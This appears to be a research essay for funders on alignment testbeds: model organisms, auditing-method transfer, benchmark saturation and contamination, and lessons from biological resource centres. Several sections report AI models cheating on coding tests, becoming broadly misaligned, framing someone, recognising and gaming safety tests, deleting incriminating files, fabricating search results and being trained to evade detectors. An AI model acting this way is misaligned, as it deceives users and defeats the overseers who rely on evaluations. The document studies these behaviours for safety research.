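Other organisms contradict themselves. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions, each 20 times, and counted the incompatible positions among the answers. Ordinary frontier models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and narrow training multiplied that average by 1.1 to 2.3. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another organism, which other researchers had described as adopting the persona of Hitler, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. It had apparently learned to bring up Hitler in any context, and may have had no stable persona for an auditor to find.

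Graham and colleagues tested model organisms based on GPT-4.1, not the three that Turner and colleagues published. Two of the least coherent had also become much worse at school mathematics, so some of the contradictions may reflect general damage to the models. Still, a misaligned system that carries out a plan over weeks would have to be more consistent than these models, and methods tuned on them may rely on confusion that such a system would not show.

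Fixing one flaw in a model organism can create another. In a small trial, Graham and colleagues restored coherence by mixing harmless data into the training data. But Wang and colleagues found in all six of their comparisons that mixing in general chat data made a model's reasoning look less natural, because the model copied the style of the added text. Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing did not reliably make quirks harder to read.

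Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski's organisms and found evidence that organisms do not always make tools look too good. The more general knowledge an organism had kept, the better one simple tool for reading activations worked on it (a correlation of 0.76). In medical organisms that they built with planted biases, the relationship depended on the bias. Organisms biased by a patient's race were easier to read if they had kept more medical skill, while those biased by gender were harder to read if they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, so they do not show that the damage itself changed the results. But a funder still cannot tell whether a damaged organism makes tools look better or worse than they are, and so cannot correct for the damage by simply discounting the results.

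### Misalignment that arises during training

Supporters can answer many of these objections by building organisms without telling them to be misaligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave 103 programming problems to Llama 3.3 70B, with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail. The model could still cheat to get full marks, either by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. The researchers rewarded it for passing and never showed it an example of wider misbehaviour.

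As models learned to cheat in training, their average misalignment on tests of other behavior also rose. One test made the model a trading assistant whose role would grow if the firm caught another human manager breaking the rules, and checked whether the model would frame someone. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase in misalignment, so the misalignment was a side effect of training, as it would be if a real system became misaligned by accident.

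Jose and Stastny then tried two ways to keep cheating from leading to bad behavior elsewhere. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never cheated. They also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as acceptable. This seemed to work at first, because the model then spoke well of cheating even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

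That result is also a reason for caution about model organisms, because Sheshadri and colleagues used synthetic documents to instill traits in half of theirs. Such a model may profess or display a trait but lack some of what would accompany it in a model that acquired it through experience. But when Jose and Stastny used synthetic documents to link cheating with particular ethical views that the model did not already associate with it, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. The method seems better at creating a new association than at overriding an old one.

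The experiment was only partly natural, because the instructions hinted at how to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes a more ordinary way for models to learn to cheat. Developers often train one model on another's solutions, and they may not notice that a few of those solutions cheat. When as few as 1% did, models picked up the habit, and later reinforcement learning strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

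Results sometimes differ even among realistic model organisms. Jose and Stastny note that another group trained other models to cheat in a similar way and found no measurable benefit from telling them that cheating was acceptable. A method that prevents accidental misalignment in one model may need to be tested again in the next.

### The nearest thing to a transfer test

Researchers have tried several methods from model-organism work on models that were not built for research. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese open-weight models, which often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or make false claims about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently contain knowledge that their answers usually leave out. The team wrote 90 questions, collected more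 than 1,500 true facts from a model without this censorship, and measured how many of those facts each method elicited from two Qwen3 models.

AuditBench also tested several of these methods, so the results can be compared. Its figures for the prompting tools come from versions in which a second model writes the prompts. Conversation alone scored 35.5% in AuditBench.

| Method | Organisms in AuditBench | Censored Qwen3 models |
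|---|---|---|
| Continue a plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% | Among the most effective methods |
| Continue a reply whose opening the auditor has written | 51.6% | Revealed notably more true facts |
| Write the user's next message | 53.2% | Less honest than with no method at all |
| Sparse autoencoders | Little benefit overall | No good evidence that they helped |

Two of the three prompting methods carried over. The third, asking the model to write the user's next message, had been the second-best tool on AuditBench but failed badly on the two Qwen3 models. One usually stopped too soon to reveal anything, and the other gave its usual censored answer. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped teams in the 2025 auditing game, mostly picked out features tied to words already in the text.

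Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty also worked, raising the share of facts one model revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. Methods that need no access to a model's internals also worked on much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. To detect false answers, it was nearly enough to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. None of the methods removed every falsehood.

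The comparison is encouraging but loose. Sheshadri and colleagues measured whether an investigator could name an unknown behaviour, while Casademunt and colleagues knew what the models were hiding and counted facts. They also adjusted each method on ten censored questions before the main test, so they did not measure how well a method tuned only on organisms would do. The censorship is a real product feature, which makes it more natural than a research organism's behaviour, but developers trained it in on purpose, so it isn't misalignment that arose against their wishes.

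### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would have to use misalignment that nobody intended but that researchers could still verify. Reinforcement learning on tasks that reward cheating comes closest, because researchers can record the cheating. Countdown-Code, for example, checks separately whether a model passed the test and whether its mathematics was correct. The test could run in five steps:

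1. Teams tune their detection methods on organisms only, then freeze them.
2. A separate group trains many models on tasks where cheating pays, without hints or examples of harmful behaviour. It keeps the models that became broadly misaligned, and as controls it keeps others trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed.
3. The group trains some of the misaligned models further to evade detection. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors on 13 organisms, describes training organisms directly against detectors as an important next step.
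4. Auditors who do not know which models are which apply every frozen method, along with plain conversation, to these models and to a fresh set of organisms.
5. They compare how the methods rank on the two sets, and count how often each method accuses a harmless model.

The ranking of methods matters more than their success rates. If every method works half as well on accidental misalignment as on model organisms, but the best one is still the best, the organisms are still a useful testbed. With 13 methods, the two rankings would need a correlation of about 0.56 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The organisms should also come from many training recipes, including the imitators that Szablewski and colleagues found cheap to make and hard to interpret, because a poor match between the rankings might otherwise reflect only one bad recipe.

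Even this test would not settle whether the results carry over to a model that has learned to hide a long-term plan, since such a model may differ from one that cheats on programming tasks. AI companies could help by keeping early versions of their models that deceive users and letting outside auditors try frozen methods on them. Casademunt and colleagues mention one such version of Claude Opus 4.5, which made up a report of search results, knowing that the user could not check it.

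The result could change what a funder pays for. If the rankings agree, a large and varied set of shared organisms is a good investment, because each new method can be tested on it cheaply. If they agree for methods that question a model but not for methods that read its activations, the funder could keep paying for organisms to test the questioning methods and look for natural cases to test the others. If they don't agree at all, the money would do more good if spent on training environments where misalignment arises by itself.

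## How long tools, testbeds and evaluations stay useful

A testbed whose results carry over to real systems is still a poor investment if it goes out of date before many people have used it. Enablers age in four main ways. A test saturates when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Its questions may contain errors or leak into models' training data (contamination). Models may learn to recognise the test and behave better than they otherwise would. Software stops working when models, or the ways of accessing them, change.

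Most of the cases with known dates are capability tests, because AI companies publish new scores with nearly every release. Fewer safety tests have known dates, and those that do are no more encouraging about how long a test stays useful.

### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed useful for 14 months. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% and described the tier as saturated.

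OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of one. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, though the difference is not statistically significant.

METR no longer has enough long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, none longer than 30 hours. If a model completes most of the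 long tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a length for which there is hardly any data. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, but on 8 May it added a notice to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for patterns across 60 benchmarks. They measured saturation as

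S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, how much it would vary by chance). When S is near 1, the top models are too close to separate. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated chance variation. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 81% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 75%, their measure of saturation, S, is 0.79. If all 500 questions count, S is below 0.01, which is very low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly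 changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their count of saturated ones.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, although the formula guarantees part of that result. Expert-built benchmarks were also less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

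### Errors and contamination

SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix faults in real software, stayed useful for 18 months. The model gets a program's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI released the best 500 in August 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

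These flaws were there from the start, but they mattered more as models improved. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. When models fail most problems, that many flawed ones hardly affect a comparison. But the best model in early 2026 scored 80.9%, so it failed about 96 problems, and as many as 82 of those could be flawed.

The audit also found contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge, and in one case it referred to the software's later release notes in its written reasoning.

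OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Meanwhile, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

FrontierMath had a similar problem. Epoch AI estimated at release that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. By June 2026 it had found errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. About three months after the repair, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the tier. The repair made that score more meaningful but did little to extend the test's useful life.

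### Evaluation awareness

A safety test that no longer works can still produce good results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 honeypots, which are scenarios where a model could do something harmful and apparently escape notice. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it might be in a test.

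Anthropic's researchers checked whether this recognition explained the good behaviour by steering the model away from directions in its activations that represent the idea of a test. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions, but stayed between 0% and 5% with most of them. Steering along ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause it.

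In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It normally refused emphatically, but when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss some cases where it recognizes a test.

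Results differed between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Recognition therefore explains only part of the improvement. If it explained all of it, suppressing it should have brought the sabotage rate much closer to Sonnet 4's. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise cautions that the results do not show that the model is secretly misaligned. The results also do not measure its real behaviour precisely. The true sabotage rate could be higher if the suppression was incomplete, or lower if the steering impaired the model's judgement.

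With its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic stopped reporting full results for another set of tests, which tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explained in the system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Haiku often recognised the tests and that they were many variants of just three scenarios. Writing more variants would not have made the tests any harder to recognise.

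Developers have responded by making tests more realistic and varied, and by suppressing models' recognition that they are being tested, as Anthropic did. Suppression requires access to a model's internals, and researchers have to find suitable directions in them again for each new model. Petri's third version, released in May 2026, aimed for realism with the Petri Dish add-on, which uses a deployed agent's real software. Anthropic also split the auditor and the model under test into separate components, so researchers can improve one without rebuilding the other. Petri's original settings needed this major overhaul after seven months, so they lasted less time than FrontierMath Tier 4 or SWE-bench Verified.

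### Broken software and lost access

Software problems are less dramatic and easier to repair. METR runs each task six times for every model it measures, about 1,000 runs in all. This should theoretically take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because new models have unfamiliar interfaces, the software that runs the tasks breaks, and some tasks need fixing.

Repairs can also come too late to help much. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the code for running the benchmark was significantly upgraded in February 2026, the same month OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only the 484 of 500 problems that it could validate on its own systems.

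Problems caused by a change of model are harder to fix. A sparse autoencoder works on the activations of the model it was trained on, so a public collection of them needs replacing when researchers move to a new model. Model organisms are also tied to particular models. Anyone can still download the emergent-misalignment organisms based on Qwen2.5-14B, but researchers learn less from them about current systems each year. If a company withdraws a hosted model, however, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

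### The cost of a useful month

Suppose a team that costs £50,000 a month takes six months to build a testbed, for a total of £300,000. Without upkeep, the testbed is useful for 14 months. A second testbed costs the same to build but stays current if someone spends £60,000 a year, a fifth of the build cost, on upkeep.

| Testbed | Useful life | Total cost | Cost per useful month |
|---|---|---|---|
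| Without upkeep | 14 months | £300,000 | £21,400 |
| With upkeep | 14 months | £370,000 | £26,400 |
| With upkeep | 2 years | £420,000 | £17,500 |
| With upkeep | 5 years | £600,000 | £10,000 |

The maintained testbed becomes the cheaper option after about 18 months. Over five years it costs less than half as much per useful month, and it would stay cheaper on that measure until annual upkeep reached about two-thirds of the build cost. It is also available without gaps, whereas a funder who starts a new six-month build only when the old testbed expires has a working one for 14 months out of every 20.

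Slow building is particularly expensive. A test aimed at current models may start to go out of date while the team is still building it. Suppose models overtake the test 20 months after the project starts. A six-month build costing £300,000 leaves 14 useful months, at about £21,400 a month. A twelve-month build by the same team costs £600,000 and leaves eight useful months, at £75,000 a month.

The least certain assumption is that a fifth of the build cost is enough for upkeep. It might pay for repairing code and correcting errors, but a saturated test needs harder questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of these rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write them. They assume this in their model rather than derive it, but the history of benchmarks is consistent with it. They note that models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, an earlier language benchmark,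 within 18 months of its release. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted almost as long, but only because professional mathematicians wrote problems that could take days. If upkeep started at £60,000 and rose by half every year, the maintained testbed would cost about £18,200 per useful month over five years and lose most of its advantage.

AI may lower some of these costs. OpenAI used AI agents to look for faults in SWE-Bench Pro, and thinks flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago. Writing good new tests seems harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations in November 2026, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

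### What lasts longer

Frameworks usually outlast the tests that people run on them. Inspect has been public since 2024, and groups have replaced many of the tests built on it but kept Inspect. Petri also stayed in use after an overhaul of its settings. But a framework lasts only if enough people keep using and repairing it. Apollo Research, for example, dropped its own working framework and switched to Inspect.

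Measurement methods also outlast particular scores. METR has kept the time horizon as its measure since March 2025 while changing the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the larger task suite it adopted in January 2026 gave the same long-run doubling time of 196 days. In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, so the method remained usable after the earlier tasks failed at horizons of 16 hours.

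However, the method is starting to work less well. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The method also depends on knowing how long people take. Timing a specialist for several weeks on each task would be very expensive, so METR relies on estimates for some tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR cares about are becoming harder to measure.

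In mathematics, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids the need to write new questions by using 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Since the problems were unsolved, a model cannot have memorised a published answer. It has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the benchmark needs no answer key, which could contain errors. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 for each model tested, partly offsets the saving on writing questions. Alignment has no obvious equivalent, because few of its open questions have answers that a program can check.

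Theory can last longest. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people, relates the chance of a correct answer to the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Esposito and Zhang use it to think about AI benchmarks, and METR's curve has a similar form. By contrast, the code for running one benchmark needed a major upgrade within two years. But looking only at theories still in use makes theory seem longer-lasting than it is, because it leaves out the ones people abandoned. A theory can also be tied to one kind of model. The Alignment Research Center expects to need a separate algorithm for each kind of network, so a change of architecture would make some of its work obsolete.

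### Whether short lives are a reason not to fund enablers

These cases can be read as evidence that enablers are a bad investment. A funder who pays for a hard test in 2026 will probably have to pay for a harder one in 2027, and the old one will be worth little. A working method for aligning models, or a theory that correctly predicts how they generalise, could be useful for much longer. This argument applies most strongly to fixed sets of questions that take a year or more to write, and to safety tests with only a few basic scenarios.

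The other reading is that funders should pay for enablers continuously instead of through one-off grants. The questions and settings usually expire fastest, while the framework and method can be reused. An evaluation that prevents one dangerous release is worth its cost even if models recognise it a month later. The weight a funder gives to lifespan should therefore depend on which decisions the test can change while it works.

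The second reading fits the cases better for frameworks and methods, and the first fits better for fixed sets of questions. With continuous funding, people may go on maintaining a test after it has stopped being informative. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. Any funder could promise several years of upkeep but release each year's money only after a check that the test still works.

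For a capability test, the maintainers could check whether differences between the best models are larger than chance, and whether a sample of the remaining failures are really the models' fault. For a safety test, they would have to show, in addition to good scores, that models behave the same way when they do not recognise the test. With closed models, they can do that only if the company either suppresses the recognition for them or gives them access to the model's internals.

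## What shared infrastructure returned in other sciences

Inspect, one of the most widely shared tools in alignment research, has been public only since 2024, so nobody can yet measure its returns over ten or twenty years. Biologists have shared cells, data and software for much longer, and economists have tried to measure the returns.

### Living libraries of cells

A biological resource centre collects cell lines, microorganisms and DNA, checks their identity, and supplies samples to scientists building on earlier work. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, with more than a million items. The checks matter because contamination can go unnoticed for years. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that cancer cells from one patient, Henrietta Lacks, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer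 research.

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern 2010), a study of ATCC published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011. Furman and Stern asked whether depositing a material at ATCC leads more scientists to build on the paper that first described it. They could not simply count citations, because the most important materials are also the most likely to end up in a good collection, a problem economists call a selection effect. Papers whose materials went to ATCC had more than three times as many citations as similar papers in the same journals, but they might have had most of those citations anyway.

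To get around this problem, Furman and Stern looked for materials that had moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to their importance, and found three collections. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering each gave one up in the early 1980s, when the whole institution was short of money. The third began moving in 1994, after its curator, Adi Gazdar, left the US National Cancer Institute for a job in Texas. The three collections yielded 108 papers whose materials changed hands on a known date. Furman and Stern matched each paper with a control, usually the most closely related article in the same journal and year.

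They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper received 10 citations a year before its cell line moved and 9 a year afterwards, while its control fell from 5 to 3. The control lost 40% of its citations as it aged, and the same decline would have left the first paper with 6. It received 9, so the estimated effect of the move is a 50% increase.

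The real estimates ranged from 57% to 135%. Furman and Stern estimated about 125% when they assumed that both groups of papers age in the same way, and about 68% when they allowed for the possibility that the ATCC papers stay popular for longer. The increase grew slowly, from about 40% in the first years after the move to more than 125% after ten years.

They also tested other explanations. If the collections had moved because their materials were becoming fashionable, citations should have risen before the move, but they showed no clear upward trend in the preceding nine years. If scientists had switched from citing one paper to citing another by the same authors, citations to those authors' related papers should have fallen, but they rose. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time also roughly doubled. Stern told MIT News, in *How research goes viral*, that openness increases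 both the amount and the diversity of research. Fiona Murray, Stern and others have since used a similar approach to study how relaxing intellectual property rules in mouse genetics affects the variety of later research.

Citations rose by 70% for papers in leading journals and by 116% for papers in lesser-known ones, perhaps because readers had more doubts about the lesser-known journals' papers that ATCC's checks could resolve. Papers with a middling number of earlier citations also gained more than those with the most. A centre that accepted only materials already in high demand would have missed much of the benefit.

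Furman and Stern also roughly estimated value for money. Research at a top-ten biology department cost at least $2,887 per citation, while adding a material to a resource centre cost at most $10,000. A typical paper from a department outside the top ten receives 14.3 citations in five years. A 68% increase adds 9.7 citations, at about $1,030 each. For the papers in the study, which were unusually successful, the cost per added citation falls to about $240. By these estimates, an extra dollar spent on the centre produces between three and twelve times as many citations as one spent on new research.

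That calculation is for adding one more deposit to an existing centre, so it is of little help in deciding whether to build a new one. The evidence comes from only three transfers, two of which happened at almost the same time. Citations are evidence that people used a material, but not that they learned anything important from it.

Other scientists could already get all of these materials before the move, so the study measures what professional checking, storage and distribution add to informal sharing. For a funder of alignment research, this is more direct evidence for paying people to maintain existing tools, such as the shared tests in Inspect Evals, than for building new ones.

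### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank's benefits are more famous, but the evidence for them is weaker. Structural biologists set it up in 1971 as an open archive of the experimentally determined three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Contributing was voluntary at first. By the 1980s it was clear that valuable data would be lost, and Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned for journals to refuse papers whose authors had not deposited their structures. According to Berman and Burley's *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, an international union of crystallographers published guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually made deposition compulsory. The archive reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and now has more than 230,000.

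In 2017, analysts at Rutgers University, which helps run the Protein Data Bank, estimated that replacing the archive's contents would cost $12 billion. RCSB PDB's *Impact* now puts the figure at more than $20 billion, based on more than 200,000 structures at an assumed $100,000 each.

Replacement cost is a poor measure of value because it measures what scientists spent rather than what anyone gained. If a fire destroyed every copy, scientists would probably redo only the structures they still needed. Most of the $20 billion is also the cost of experiments that other grants paid for. Berman and Burley, who have both helped to lead the archive, put the cost of preserving the data at about 1% of the cost of producing it, or roughly $200 million on the same assumptions. A funder would need to compare that $200 million with what science would have lost without a common archive, which nobody has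 measured.

The best-known benefit came half a century after the archive opened in 1971, and the founders could not have planned for it. Google DeepMind used public data of this kind to train AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Before AlphaFold 2 was released in 2021, scientists had determined the structures of about 180,000 proteins by experiment. AlphaFold 2 made accurate predictions possible for more than 200 million, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

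A funder should credit the archive with only part of AlphaFold's benefit. Google DeepMind needed the archive's data, but it also needed the scientists who did the experiments and its own researchers. Crediting each of the three with the full benefit would count the same benefit three times.

### The value of open biological data

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) maintains about 30 open collections of biological data, most of them with outside partners. The collections are free, so they have no market price. Frontier Economics' *Open Data* (2026) estimates their value in four ways, using a survey of more than 2,500 users and an estimate that about 520,000 people use the data directly each year.

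| Measure | What it counts | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | What users say they would pay to keep access | £1.5bn | £1.7bn |
| Efficiency | The working time users say the data saves them | About £8.2bn | £11.8bn |
| Value of users' time | The time people spend using the data | £6.7bn | £5.8bn |
| Return on enabled research | Benefits to society from research the data makes possible | £4.9bn | £6.3bn |

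All four are annual figures at 2025 prices. They overlap, so adding them up would double-count. For example, the estimate of enabled research partly relies on the same answers about time as the two measures above it.

In the first two rows, the efficiency figure is about £22,700 a year for each of the 520,000 users, but willingness to pay is only about £3,300. Frontier Economics explains that many respondents answered based on what their budgets would allow rather than what the data was worth to them. That is plausible, since a doctoral student who saves hundreds of hours can't spend money the university has not provided. But people are also bad at guessing how long their work would have taken without a familiar tool. Respondents reported saving 11 hours a week on average, and an error of a few hours would change the total by billions of pounds.

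The third measure fell, and it is hard to tell whether that is good or bad. Users may have found the data less valuable, found faster ways to get what they needed, or reached the same data through other tools built on it. A funder who relies on this measure could cut support for a tool because it became quicker to use.

EMBL's *Economic impact report examines the value of open biodata infrastructure* describes the study as independent but acknowledges that EMBL-EBI commissioned it. The economists were cautious in some respects. For example, they left out people who use EMBL-EBI's data through someone else's database, although over a third of respondents build such resources. But the estimates depend on who answered the survey. Enthusiasts are more likely to respond, and if they also use the service more than other people do, scaling up their answers to 520,000 users would make the total too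 high.

The size of the user base is a reason not to apply these figures to alignment. A database with half a million users can be worth a large budget even if it saves each of them only a little time. A tool for detecting hidden goals might have a few hundred users, so its funding has to be justified by what they do with it.

### How caBIG went wrong

Infrastructure can disappoint even when it has generous funding, open code and a worthy aim. In 2004, the US National Cancer Institute launched the Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid (caBIG), a programme to let cancer researchers and doctors across the country share data and software. Its annual budget grew from about $15 million to more than $47 million by 2010, and it received a further $87–100 million from the government's economic stimulus.

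Even the total cost was unclear. Programme officials had put it at $200 million over six years, according to The Cancer Letter's *How NCI's Plans for Software Giveaway Sank In Scientific and Legal Disputes* (2011). An outside working group put it at $350 million or more. The group interviewed 59 people at 46 institutions for its report, the National Cancer Institute's *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011). It had expected polarised opinions, but supporters and critics made many of the same points.

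Everyone agreed that the original goals were worthwhile, but the programme had started from what was technically possible instead of what cancer researchers needed to do. It spent $9.8 million on caGRID, a system for linking computers and data across institutions, without a clear example of the research it would enable, and another $9.3 million on caArray, although similar commercial and open tools already existed. The working group struggled to find any project that could not have used cheaper or existing software.

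Few cancer centres adopted caBIG's full system for managing clinical trials. Many of those that tried parts of it ran only small pilots, which hardly affected their main work. A funder could not have learned this from the list of 51 participating centres that caBIG's leaders supplied. The working group had to ask to find out how little some of them used the software.

At least $60 million, about a sixth of the total, also went to outside contractors who managed much of the programme. caBIG's projects had not gone through the National Cancer Institute's usual scientific review, so specialists had little chance to object while the plans were still easy to change. The institute's *caBIG® Program Update* (2011) said the effort had "drifted from its core mission".

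Some of caBIG did work. Its common vocabulary and data exchange formats spread widely in clinical cancer research, and the working group thought they were among the programme's most important contributions. Daniel Masys, a biomedical informatics specialist, defended them a year later in The ASCO Post, saying that "caBIG really works". A handful of the laboratory tools also found many users. Most of these began in academic laboratories, where they were already successful, while the tools caBIG started itself were generally less popular and much more expensive.

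That last comparison is a little unfair, because caBIG adopted academic tools after they had proved useful, and nobody counted those that had failed earlier. But a funder can do the same by waiting until a research group has built something other people want, then paying to make it reliable.

caBIG was also difficult to stop. The working group recommended an immediate halt to most software development and a year without new projects, but it exempted several tools and the clinical trials that depended on it. The group also asked for a plan to help laboratories that could no longer work without the software. Proffitt (2012), in *Future Under Review for caBIG and NCI's Informatics Strategy*, found the programme still operating a year later under a new interim director. The institute created a successor in May 2012.

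### The failures that nobody studies

These cases are not a fair sample of shared infrastructure. Economists study ATCC, the Protein Data Bank and EMBL-EBI because they lasted and became important, and institutions that commission studies of their own value have usually survived long enough to afford them. caBIG is documented in detail because it was expensive enough to embarrass a government agency. Smaller failures mostly leave little record. An early draft of Furman and Stern's *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2006) mentions three university collections of microorganisms that needed a new home in January 2002, two of which were defunct by July.

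Suppose funders build ten archives for £10 million each. One produces benefits worth £100 million and the other nine produce nothing. An economist who studies only the successful one will correctly report a return of ten to one, but across all ten the funders spent £100 million and got £100 million back.

Unexpected windfalls have the same problem. In the late 1960s, biologists discovered a heat-resistant microorganism in the hot springs of Yellowstone. ATCC began to store it around that time, though it had no obvious use. More than 15 years later it was essential to the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that transformed biology and won Kary Mullis a share of a Nobel Prize. Like AlphaFold, this case shows that keeping apparently useless things can be very valuable. But ATCC keeps more than a million items, and we can't tell from one of them what the average item is worth.

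Furman and Stern's main result is less prone to this bias because they compared the same papers before and after a move unrelated to the papers' success. But the centre they studied is the largest in the world and one of the best run, so a new centre with less money or weaker staff might do much worse.

### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Biologists store data that stays relevant. A protein structure measured correctly in 1975 is still correct, and people still have the protein. Model organisms in alignment research lose relevance as companies move on to new AI models. Publication can also spoil an alignment test, but it does no harm to a protein structure.

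Shared resources in biology also had many years to produce their benefits. The Protein Data Bank took 28 years to collect its first 10,000 structures and about 50 to make AlphaFold possible. Even the ATCC effect took ten years to reach its full size. A testbed that lasts 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, would provide only the first and smallest part of such a slow-growing benefit.

Success was also easier to recognise. Google DeepMind could compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures that experiments had already revealed. Alignment researchers have no comparable set of AI systems reliably labelled as aligned or misaligned, and it is not clear how anyone could make one. This especially weakens the citation evidence. In biology, a paper that more people use is at least likely to be helping them make discoveries. In alignment, critics say that citations are one of the visible rewards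 pulling research away from safety, so doubling them might not be progress.

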